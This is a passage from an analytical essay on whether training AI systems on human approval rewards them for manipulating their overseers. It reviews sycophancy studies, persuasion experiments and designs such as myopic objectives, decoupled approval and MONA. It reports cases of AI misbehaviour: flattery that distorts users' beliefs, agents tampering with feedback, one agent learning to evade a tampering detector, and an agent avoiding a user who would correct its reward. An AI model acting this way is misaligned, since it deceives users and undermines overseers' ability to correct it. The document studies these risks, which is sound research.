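Approval also affected the decision to release the model. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company's automated evaluations looked good, none of its release tests tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers, so the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the fault also counted as evidence that the model was ready.

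The case shows that ratings from real users can push a widely used model toward flattery. But OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. It also didn't report whether the flattery changed anyone's beliefs or values. Users might have liked the model simply because people enjoy compliments.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test, also in a live product, of a chatbot trained partly to attract "Love" reactions from users. The test randomly assigned users to an unchanged model, a moderately optimized one or an aggressively optimized one, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the unchanged model, the moderate version received 9.7% more Love reactions and the aggressive version 28% more. The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily,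 perhaps because people reward a warm goodbye. This shows that optimizing for approval yields more approval from real people, along with behavior nobody asked for, but the reactions don't measure whether the people themselves changed.

A chatbot could also improve its ratings by changing what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users learn which requests a model handles well and adjust their prompts. A model can therefore raise its average score without improving on any single prompt, by leading people to ask questions it already answers well. This influence would be mild and often harmless, but it would look like progress in a comparison of average ratings.

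### What agreement does to people

In experiments on sycophantic assistants, researchers set how agreeable an assistant is and then measure what happens to the people who use it. Because the researchers set the agreeableness themselves, these experiments don't study training on approval.

People tend to rate agreement highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher on average than that of a less agreeable model's. The difference was the same whether they read about hypothetical situations or talked with the model themselves. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morality.

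*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people also penalize candor. Participants discussed a topic with an assistant in one of four styles: objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They rated the objective assistant lowest on respect, at an average of 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective assistant also had about five times the odds of the ordinary one of leaving people less confident in their opinions, though the overall test for differences in lost confidence narrowly missed significance. Such doubt may often be good for people, even though they rated this assistant lower.

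*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which conversations with agreeable models left participants with more extreme and more certain attitudes, and with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. In studies of personal conflicts, sycophantic models made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people trusted these models more and considered them less biased.

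The conversations that distorted people's judgment also earned better ratings, but these results don't show that the distortion caused the ratings. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that her sister owes her an apology may rate it highly because it changed her mind, or because she enjoyed hearing that she was right.

Most experiments of this kind involve a short exchange, which is a poor test of whether someone's values have shifted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. Over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. This is closer to a change in what people care about than a mistaken belief is, because it affects how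 satisfying they find a central part of their lives. If people turn to the assistant more as a result, it will have become more valuable to them partly by making human company less satisfying. But three weeks is still short, and how satisfying people find company isn't quite the same as how much they value it.

Journalists and support groups have described much more dramatic changes. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots made people very confident in outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In the paper's simulations, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so the people in these cases need not have been unusually irrational. However, the cases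 have no comparison group, and the simulations assume that the chatbot is sycophantic, so they don't show whether training on approval made it that way.

### Ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, used an automated pipeline to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's picture of reality, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to reflect her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows whether the harm happened.

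Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Typically, the user asked for validation, Claude supplied it, and the user built on it. Some users became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and, as a result, ended relationships or confronted people.

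Sharma and colleagues examined how people rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across subject areas.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. People still rated conversations above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't really theirs, largely because the signs of such harm often included regret. People therefore marked the assistant down for harms they noticed, but rated it well when they had adopted false beliefs without realizing it. For example, someone who regrets sending her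 ex a message drafted by Claude will give it a low rating, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful for it.

In the large random sample, the researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018%, but no actual distortion of value judgments. That isn't strong evidence of safety, because the method depended on people recognizing and mentioning the problem in the same conversation, and people whose values had changed without their noticing would have no reason to complain.

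The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. People choose whether to leave one, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was itself a version of Claude. It came within one severity level of human judges more than 95% of the time, but that standard is easy to meet on a scale with only four levels.

The study also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward the same behavior. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, an RLHF reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the model had favored disempowering answers, choosing from more candidates would have raised the share of disempowering answers kept, but that share hardly rose or fell.

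Raw user ratings tended to favor disempowering conversations, but a reward signal that developers had designed more carefully was roughly neutral. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the primary reward signal held sycophancy in check until the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The incentive seems to depend heavily on whose approval developers use and what they combine it with.

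### The ability to persuade

A system might be very good at changing people's minds even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The study compared AI models instructed to persuade people on British policy questions with human persuaders who had strong financial incentives.

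AI was more persuasive than every group it was compared with. On a 100-point scale of agreement, it shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

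The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made many more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

Immediately after talking to an AI for about a quarter of an hour, people in the experiment were 12.9 points closer to its position than they would otherwise have been. Five to ten months later, they were still 1.9 points closer, a small but lasting change. An overseer who works with a system every day would have far more exposure, and the experiment can't show how that would affect her.

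These studies don't show that the models had an incentive to persuade, because the researchers told them to do it. They do support the premise that a system's actions can change the person who judges it, and they show that current systems are capable of this. One result hints at how approval might reward the ability. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the speed and length of the AI's replies, people were less persuaded and also rated it lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If developers trained a chatbot on ratings like these, the training could favor making many persuasive claims, whether or not they were true, even if nobody intended to make the chatbot persuasive.

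### A changed judge or a taste for agreement

The main rival explanation for much of this evidence is that people like agreement, so a flattering chatbot satisfies a taste its users already had. This could account for the GPT-4o episode, most of the difference in ratings between agreeable and objective assistants, the thumbs-up on Claude's more troubling conversations, and the results in two of the four settings in the simulated-feedback experiment. It doesn't explain why evaluators accepted wrong answers, because they were trying to find the truth and earned more money for finding it.

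Most of these studies lack the comparison needed to tell whether an assistant increased its users' taste for flattery or catered to a taste they already had. Researchers could have one group use a sycophantic assistant for several months and another use a candid one, then ask both to rate the same new set of answers. If the first group rated flattering answers higher than the second did, the assistant would have increased its users' taste for flattery, whereas equal ratings would mean the taste was already there. The three-week experiment comes closest to this comparison because it followed people's reactions over time.

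It is also uncertain how much sycophancy results from training on approval. Williams and colleagues note that some of it may come from the human writing that models learn to imitate before anyone rates their answers.

Whichever explanation is right, high approval is a poor sign that the overseer is getting what she needs, but the explanations call for different remedies. Developers can counter a taste for flattery by choosing better raters, giving them more time or checking answers against known facts. These measures should also help against the false beliefs that Wen and colleagues found, but they would do much less for an overseer whose values had changed.

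That kind of change is still mostly a prediction. The simulated recommender shows it clearly, and the three-week study gives an early sign of something like it in real people. In the persuasion experiments, attitudes changed by a single conversation mostly drifted back. No system in these studies used the remaining way of corrupting a verdict, which is to tamper with the record of a rating.

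## Can the overseer's own disapproval of manipulation prevent it?

Most people don't want to be manipulated. If an overseer doesn't, a system that does what she wants shouldn't manipulate her. This is the strongest reply to the argument that defining alignment by her wants or approval rewards a system for changing her, because it doesn't require adding anything to the definition.

### The case for relying on her wishes

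Alice's soothing assistant went wrong because its developers trained it to raise her future satisfaction, and changing her was one way to do that. Christiano's approval-directed agent has no such goal. Before making a soothing remark, it would estimate how Alice would rate the remark if she thought it over. Alice asked for help with her diet, so she would rate an attempt to talk her out of her worries very low. How satisfied she might be in December doesn't affect the estimate.

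The agent also doesn't need a definition of manipulation, since it only has to predict whether Alice would object. This lets the protection adapt to the person. Someone can choose a therapist who challenges her deepest beliefs, or refuse if she would find this intrusive.

Christiano also argues that the first version of a system doesn't have to predict approval perfectly. People usually want to know when a system is getting something wrong, so a system that does roughly what they want will point out its errors, accept corrections and let people switch it off. Researchers call such a system *corrigible*. Christiano hopes that a system which starts out corrigible enough will become more so, because its overseer wants it to be corrigible and each correction brings it closer to what she wants. It might also help her judge better, if she would approve of that.

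Mistakes may also do less damage with an approval-directed assistant. If Alice is tired and rates proposals carelessly, the assistant will probably become careless too, and she may soon notice. An assistant with a mistaken long-run goal has a reason to hide the mistake, since anyone who found it would interfere with the goal.

### Influence she would not object to

Alice's disapproval protects her only from influence she would recognize. She would object if the assistant proposed to wear down her worries over six months, but probably not if it remarked, truthfully, that one burger won't hurt her. A hundred such remarks could have the same effect as the plan without her objecting to any of them. Similarly, users in the study by Sharma and colleagues marked Claude down mainly for harms they had noticed.

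Christiano can reply that the approval that counts is the approval Alice would give on reflection, with assistants to help her, and that she might then spot the pattern. To spot it, she would need the information the system has about how its remarks affect people. A system trained on millions of conversations might use a phrase that reliably relaxes people, even if nobody has noticed the effect.

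Alice could reject every action if she doesn't understand how it works, but then she would also reject actions that are good for reasons no one can yet explain. Or she could approve an action because similar ones turned out well before, as people often have to. But she judges whether an action turned out well after it has happened, when it may already have changed her standards.

The wish not to be manipulated can change as well. It protects against a sudden attack, because the assistant can't remove the wish without first acting against it, but it protects less well against gradual change. If Alice becomes slightly more relaxed about being influenced, she will approve of slightly more influence, which may relax her further. The assistant never does anything that Alice would forbid at the time. It also can't treat every weakening of the wish as damage, since a patient who gradually comes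 to trust a good doctor has lost some of her suspicion for good reasons.

Self-correction has a similar limitation, because it depends on someone noticing the error. If the assistant mistakes soothing for kindness and Alice has come to agree, neither of them will see anything to report. Alice can catch most mistakes because they leave her judgment intact, but a mistake about what counts as interfering with her judgment can damage the judgment she needs to catch it. A roughly aligned system could therefore keep this fault even while helping to fix nearly all of its others.

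### Flaws that training finds

Training can select for influence without any plan, as with the chatbot that learned to reassure its raters. The reply so far doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that any manipulation begins with a plan, which the system drops once it predicts that Alice would object.

Suppose Alice stops checking an argument when it is laid out in a certain way. During training, the system tries many layouts, and Alice's ratings reinforce this one. The system might be thinking only about how to explain a recipe. Being smarter than the system doesn't help Alice much, because it was the training process that searched for her weakness, and it could try millions of variations.

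As a defense, Alice could save many versions of the system during training. Training usually changes a system gradually, so there should be a last version that she can still judge reliably. She could find it by testing the version from halfway through training, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on, and then retrain from there. But this works only if training is gradual and something looks wrong before the flaw takes effect. If a series of innocent-looking improvements leads to the layout that stops her checking, she has no reason to intervene.

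Another defense is to train the system to imitate answers that a careful overseer would write herself. This gives the system less opportunity to find flaws in her ratings, because it isn't searching for whatever she rates highly. But imitation tends to limit the system to what she can produce, with whatever help she has, and developers often choose reinforcement learning to go beyond that.

### Ignoring later consequences

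The reply also has a technical form, which changes what training rewards instead of relying on the overseer to object. She judges one action at a time, and the system ignores everything that happens afterwards. At each step *t*, a system with this *myopic objective* chooses the action with the highest expected value of

R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

A myopic system counts only the score the person would give in their present cognitive state, not any later score. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system that added up his reactions over ten steps would influence him. A myopic system that starts with Bob in his natural state compares −100 for showing him the theories with 10 for doing nothing, so it does nothing. It makes the same comparison at the next step and never influences him, so Bob's own distaste for the theories is enough to protect him, as the reply predicts.

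However, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts interacting with him, it keeps showing him the theories, because influenced Bob rates them at 100. A myopic trainer leaves Diana tired on the couch indefinitely, even though she would want the nudges once she had some energy. The myopic objective tends to preserve whatever state the person is in, good or bad.

Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by showing that the horizon matters in three ways:

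- **What the system can learn to do.** If a form of influence takes twenty steps, a system can't carry it out in training runs of ten steps, so those runs can't reward it.
- **Whether influence pays for itself.** Influence often costs reward at first, and a short horizon may end before the system recovers the cost, as with Bob.
- **Whether the system takes account of later harm.** If influence eventually lowers the system's reward, a short horizon can hide this from the system.

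Because of the third effect, influencing people can raise a system's reward even at a horizon of one, as it does with clickbait. In the model from Carroll and colleagues, a myopic recommender shows clickbait to any reader who still trusts the site, because her disappointment falls outside its horizon. If the recommender looks at least two steps ahead and replans at every step, it always chooses ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, and that its tests were successful.

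The effects can also combine. In another example, a system decides at the start whether to influence someone and can't reverse that decision. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that.

| Horizon | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
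| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The system gains from influence only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive she was trying to avoid. A real system could also have several kinds of influence available, each with its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, and which then learns to make its users addicted. They say whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies like this is an open question.

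### Systems that are myopic only on paper

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 system for choosing videos, which sounds myopic because it picked one video at a time. But it picked the video it predicted would lead to the most watch time over the whole session.

Suppose a gloomy video often puts people in the mood to watch several more. The prediction model learns from past sessions that people watch for longer after a gloomy video, so the recommender shows more of them. Developers then retrain the model on the new sessions, and it learns what happens when people watch several gloomy videos in a row. The recommender can use this to find a sequence that keeps people watching even longer, and the cycle repeats.

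This is essentially *policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method. It alternates between estimating how well each action turns out under the current policy and changing the policy to favor the best actions. If the estimates are accurate enough, it eventually finds the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. The recommender then behaves as if it were planning ahead, even though no step in the procedure instructs it to. Carroll and colleagues caution that real platforms change constantly, predict imperfectly and filter their recommendations in other ways, so nobody knows how closely they approach this result.

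### Why it matters when the judge looks

Even a truly myopic system can gain from changing its overseer if she gives her verdict after the change. Under the final reward objective discussed earlier, influencing Bob increases the system's reward even in a single step if he judges the conspiracy content afterwards, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence him.

One solution is for the overseer to judge a description of each action before the system carries it out. This works well when the action would change her only through its results. If the assistant proposes to hide Alice's salad, she can reject the idea with her judgment intact. But if it proposes to send Alice a message, she has to read the message to judge it, so the message can influence her before she decides whether to allow it.

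Chatbots are usually in this position. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard RLHF can count as myopic if we treat a whole answer as one action. A chatbot can then work out something about the user and flatter her accordingly within a single step. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also judged one piece of work at a time, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have stopped the model from misleading them.

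Having someone else judge the message would help somewhat, because an appeal to Alice's particular fears might not sway a stranger. But the system would then have an incentive to influence the stranger, and any trick that works on most people would work on both of them.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, try to get the benefit of judging an action beforehand without making the system wait for a human at every step. One of their motivating examples is a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. In their method, the overseer rates an action that the system might have taken instead of the one it took. Each step of training works like this:

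1. In situation *s*, the system draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws another action *k* from the same policy, which serves only as a question to the overseer.
3. The overseer rates how good *k* would have been in situation *s*. Her true rating is δ(s, k), but the system's action *a* may have corrupted the rating that it receives.
4. Training makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating received.

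If *a* inflates the rating, *k* gets the credit. Since the system drew *a* and *k* separately, an action gets no special credit for tampering.

The mathematical guarantee depends on an assumption about the corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume that it adds the same amount c_{s′} to the rating of every possible *k*, where s′ is the situation after the action. In the version of the method based on policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, the average update is then

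E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction of adjustment that makes *k* more likely. Because *a* and *k* are independent, the last term splits into two averages. The second average is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, leaving the update that honest ratings would have produced.

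Suppose Alice would honestly give 6 to a reminder about her diet and 4 to a soothing remark, but soothing her puts her in a generous mood that adds 5 to her next rating. With ordinary feedback, the reminder gets 6 and the soothing remark gets 9, so the assistant learns to soothe her. With decoupled approval, suppose the assistant actually soothes her half the time. Her rating then rises by 2.5 on average, whichever option it asks about. The reminder gets 8.5 and the soothing remark gets 6.5, so the assistant learns to give the reminder.

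### What happened in the experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw the blocks to change the feedback it receives. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

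They tried the method with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favors the best. They compared both versions with agents that also learned myopically from approval but received ratings of the actions they had actually taken.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
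| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval alone prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained with it didn't seek out the blocks, but they would tamper if they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients the rate fell to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably knocked the blocks by accident.

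The agent with a penalty is the experiment's closest equivalent to a system whose overseer objects to manipulation. The researchers trained a detector to recognize tampering, and it caught every tampering episode by an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen before. But when they trained a new agent against the detector, the penalty for detectable tampering taught that agent to tamper in a way the detector missed, by moving both blocks a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did better, even though its ratings included no penalty for tampering.

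The loss in performance looks small, at 13.7 points against 14.8. But the ratings in this experiment came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from humans, so they were accurate and easy to obtain. Most agents trained for around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human overseer would also have to imagine the results of actions that the system never took, which is harder than judging what happened. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

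### When influence changes what she values

The agents in this experiment tampered with the record of the feedback, not with the judge. The guarantee covers changes to the judge only if they raise or lower all her ratings equally. A good mood might do roughly that, but a change in values usually doesn't. If Alice comes to care less about her health, she rates soothing remarks higher than before, but not reminders.

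Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises its own ratings in particular, and concede that such actions violate their assumption. In the example with Alice, suppose soothing adds 5 to her rating of soothing and nothing to her rating of reminders. If *p* is the probability that the assistant soothes her, then when the assistant asks, she gives soothing an average rating of 4 + 5*p* and the reminder a 6. Training therefore discourages soothing while *p* is below 0.4 and encourages it above that. This suggests why, as Uesato and colleagues suspect, their method could still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

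But the example assumes that Alice goes back to normal before the next question. If the change lasts, she rates soothing at 9 no matter how rarely the assistant now does it, and training favors soothing from any starting point. Decoupled approval therefore protects her best from temporary changes and helps least with the lasting changes in values that are hardest to detect.

The method also assumes that the overseer can rate *k* without experiencing its effects. If *k* is a persuasive message, she has to read it to rate it, and reading it can corrupt her rating.

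### Letting the overseer do the planning

A myopic system that considers only immediate reward is of little use for long tasks. *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes that the overseer should supply the foresight. At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest expected value of

r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can therefore learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, provided she expects those benefits.

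Suppose a soothing remark to Alice lowers tonight's rating by 1 point but raises each of the next thirty by 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole month credits the remark with a net gain of 29 points. Under *MONA*, the remark gets −1 plus r^A, the value Alice expects it to contribute. This value is negative if she sees the danger and about zero if she notices nothing special about the remark. Either way, the total is about −1 or lower, so training discourages the remark.

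This largely answers the objection that Alice can't disapprove of influence she doesn't recognize. She can stop a slow campaign without recognizing it, as long as she doesn't mistake its individual steps for valuable help. *MONA* argues on similar grounds that a system trained this way has no reason to learn strategies its overseer can't follow, since they earn no extra approval and probably take some effort to carry out.

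The paper aims to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to get a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Its method doesn't prevent hacking that takes only one step, which the paper describes as easier to deal with. That seems right for many tasks, because an overseer can examine one action more closely than a long chain of them. It is less reassuring when the action is a message that affects the overseer as she reads it.

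The main drawback is that the system can plan for the long term only about as well as the overseer can. If an excellent action would succeed for reasons she can't foresee, r^A will be too low and the system won't learn to take it. Developers would want to improve her estimates by training a model to predict how well similar actions turned out. But if the model learns from Alice's later ratings, it will learn that soothing remarks come before good ratings. Using its predictions as r^A would bring back the long horizon, as YouTube's session predictions could. To keep the protection, developers have to leave out some information that would make the system more capable.

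Even when r^A comes only from Alice's own foresight, it depends on what she is like at the time. *MONA* removes a reward for changing her over many steps, but it doesn't stop her from changing. After six months with the assistant, she might become less worried about her health simply because of how it talks. She would then sincerely expect different things to be good for her, and training would use her new estimates.

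## Does it help to fix the overseer's preferences at an earlier time?

If the problem is that a changed Alice judges the assistant, one fix is to judge it only by what she wanted earlier. The developers record what she wants on the first of May, before the assistant has said anything to her, and score everything it does afterwards by that record. The assistant then gains nothing by soothing her, because the judgment of the contented Alice in December doesn't count. Unlike a myopic system, the assistant can still plan a year ahead.

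Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial reward* objective:

U_IR = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₀}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ₀}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

This objective differs from real-time reward only in that the subscript on R stays at θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system never shows him conspiracy theories, whatever the horizon, because each showing loses it 100 points and his later enthusiasm can't make up the loss.

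Developers can adopt this objective unintentionally. If they collect all the feedback for a reward model in one period and then train the system on long simulated conversations, the reward model stays at θ₀ while the simulated person changes. Carroll and colleagues think a plausible setup for training language models over long horizons would resemble this one closely.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

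Researchers who worry about agents rewriting their own reward functions arrived at a similar idea, which is to have the agent simulate where each plan would lead and score the results with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could change any part of their own code.

Write ρ_t for the settings of the reward function at step *t*. At step *k*, an ordinary agent tries to maximize

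R(s_{k+1}; ρ_{k+1}) + … + R(s_m; ρ_m)

and can raise the total by changing the later settings. Under *current-reward-function optimization*, it maximizes

R(s_{k+1}; ρ_k) + … + R(s_m; ρ_k)

The agent can't tamper with ρ_k, for the reason given earlier. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this design is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function, since it has to apply that function to possible futures.

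Initial reward always uses the settings from one fixed date, whereas this agent reads its current settings at every step. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into a goal area, then, if someone changes the settings, spend the next hour pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this time-inconsistency (TI). A *TI-considering* agent takes into account that its future self may have different aims. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will keep its present aims.

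### Rocks and diamonds

The small grid world described earlier, in which the designers want only diamonds in the goal area, shows how much this choice matters. The reward at each step is

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal)

The settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. As before, the agent can have the user correct them or flip them itself. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the agent has time to move all of them.

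| Agent | Final settings (rock, diamond) | In the goal area | Reward per step it receives | Reward per step by the designers' standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | +1, −1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | −1, +1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent flips the diamond setting and collects everything. The TI-considering agent leaves the tiles alone, but it predicts that if it meets the user, its later self will collect diamonds and no rocks. That is bad by its present settings, so it walks around her and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, because the designers were relying on her to correct the settings. This agent does worse by the designers' standard than the standard agent does.

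The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past her, its settings change, and from then on it gathers diamonds. But it has no reason to look for her either, and it gets corrected only because she stands on its route. If she stood in a far corner, it would presumably go on gathering rocks.

Neither variant is better in every case. If the reward function's settings are right at the start, the TI-considering agent will protect them from accidents, while the TI-ignoring agent will let a mistaken user spoil them. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

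### What the guarantees assume

Everitt and colleagues derive their results from three assumptions about the reward function:

1. It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does.
2. It carries no information about how the world will develop.
3. It scores states of the world, and doesn't care what the reward function itself will be at the time.

If all three assumptions hold, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it, and this requires only the first and third assumptions, because the agent plans as if it would never see the later settings.

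These assumptions can fail even for a machine. The first fails if other agents can inspect the reward function, and the agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The second fails if the user's reactions reveal something useful about the world, and a TI-considering agent may then alter its settings to see how she responds.

A human overseer's preferences meet none of these conditions. Alice acts on what she wants, so if she stops caring about her health, she will buy the burger herself. A change in her opinion can reflect new information, such as something she just learned from her doctor. She may also care a lot about what she will want in the future.

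The designer can still make the stored record of Alice's preferences private. The results then apply to that record and protect it from tampering, but they don't protect Alice herself from manipulation. An assistant that serves her May preferences has a reason to keep her worried all year, because when she is worried she eats the way she wanted to in May.

### Lock-in

An assistant like this could hold Alice to preferences she would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting a term from discussions of whether advanced AI could lock in the values of whole societies. They apply it to a single person whom a system unnaturally keeps in one state.

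Locking in a person's early preferences does the most harm when that person starts out in a bad state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to stop believing them, the system tries to draw him back in, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its client, Charlie, wants at the start. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

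Fixing the overseer's preferences at an earlier time can also stop people from having ordinary experiences. In the *Overcooked* example, suppose the human player enjoys only carrying plates. She wanders into a corner of the kitchen, finds nothing to do, and could pick up an onion on her way back and drop it into a pot. This would help the team with very little effort on her part. But delivering one onion is enough to make her like onions as much as plates, and she would then spend more of her time on onions, which have no value under her original preferences. The robot therefore has a reason to stop her from delivering that first onion.

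Developers could update the record by asking Bob again every month and retraining the system on his latest answers. This helps if something other than the system changes his preferences. If he loses interest in conspiracy theories, the retrained system will leave him alone, whereas a system trained on the fixed record would try to draw him back. But if the system has prevented such a change by keeping him among conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them, and the new record will match the old one.

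*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how much a person's preferences change instead of freezing them. At each step, it measures the distance between her preferences as they develop with the system and as they would have developed under a baseline policy. One cap, δ_max, limits how far the system may shift her preferences in a single step, and another, B, limits the total shift over the whole period. The second cap matters for Alice because a hundred small reassurances could each pass the first. Together, the caps would leave her room to grow and slow down an assistant that was gradually eroding her preferences. But they measure only the size of a change, so they could rule out a good course of therapy and allow a small push toward gambling.

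### Changing a person to serve his old goals

A system that serves a person's preferences as they were at an earlier time may still change what he wants, because its objective rewards the outcomes he wanted then, whether or not he still wants them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the "writer's curse", adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he can't stand it. Under initial reward, the system scores every step by Derek's original preferences, so the best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. As a poet, he scores his own life at −10 a step, or −1,000 over a hundred steps, but none of that counts against the policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the −10 could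 be any number, however low, without changing what the system does.

Derek no longer wants to pursue poetry, and a friend who had talked him into it would surely let him stop. Someone could defend the assistant by pointing out that Derek said he wanted this even without happiness, and that people who finish a hard degree or a long novel are often miserable along the way. That seems to me a fair defense when the person is unhappy but still wants the thing, but Derek doesn't.

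In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, the system changes a man's goal on purpose. He drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so to get him to two, the system makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original preferences, this is a complete success, and the score rises to 0. By his new preferences, the score is −5, lower than before the system helped, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

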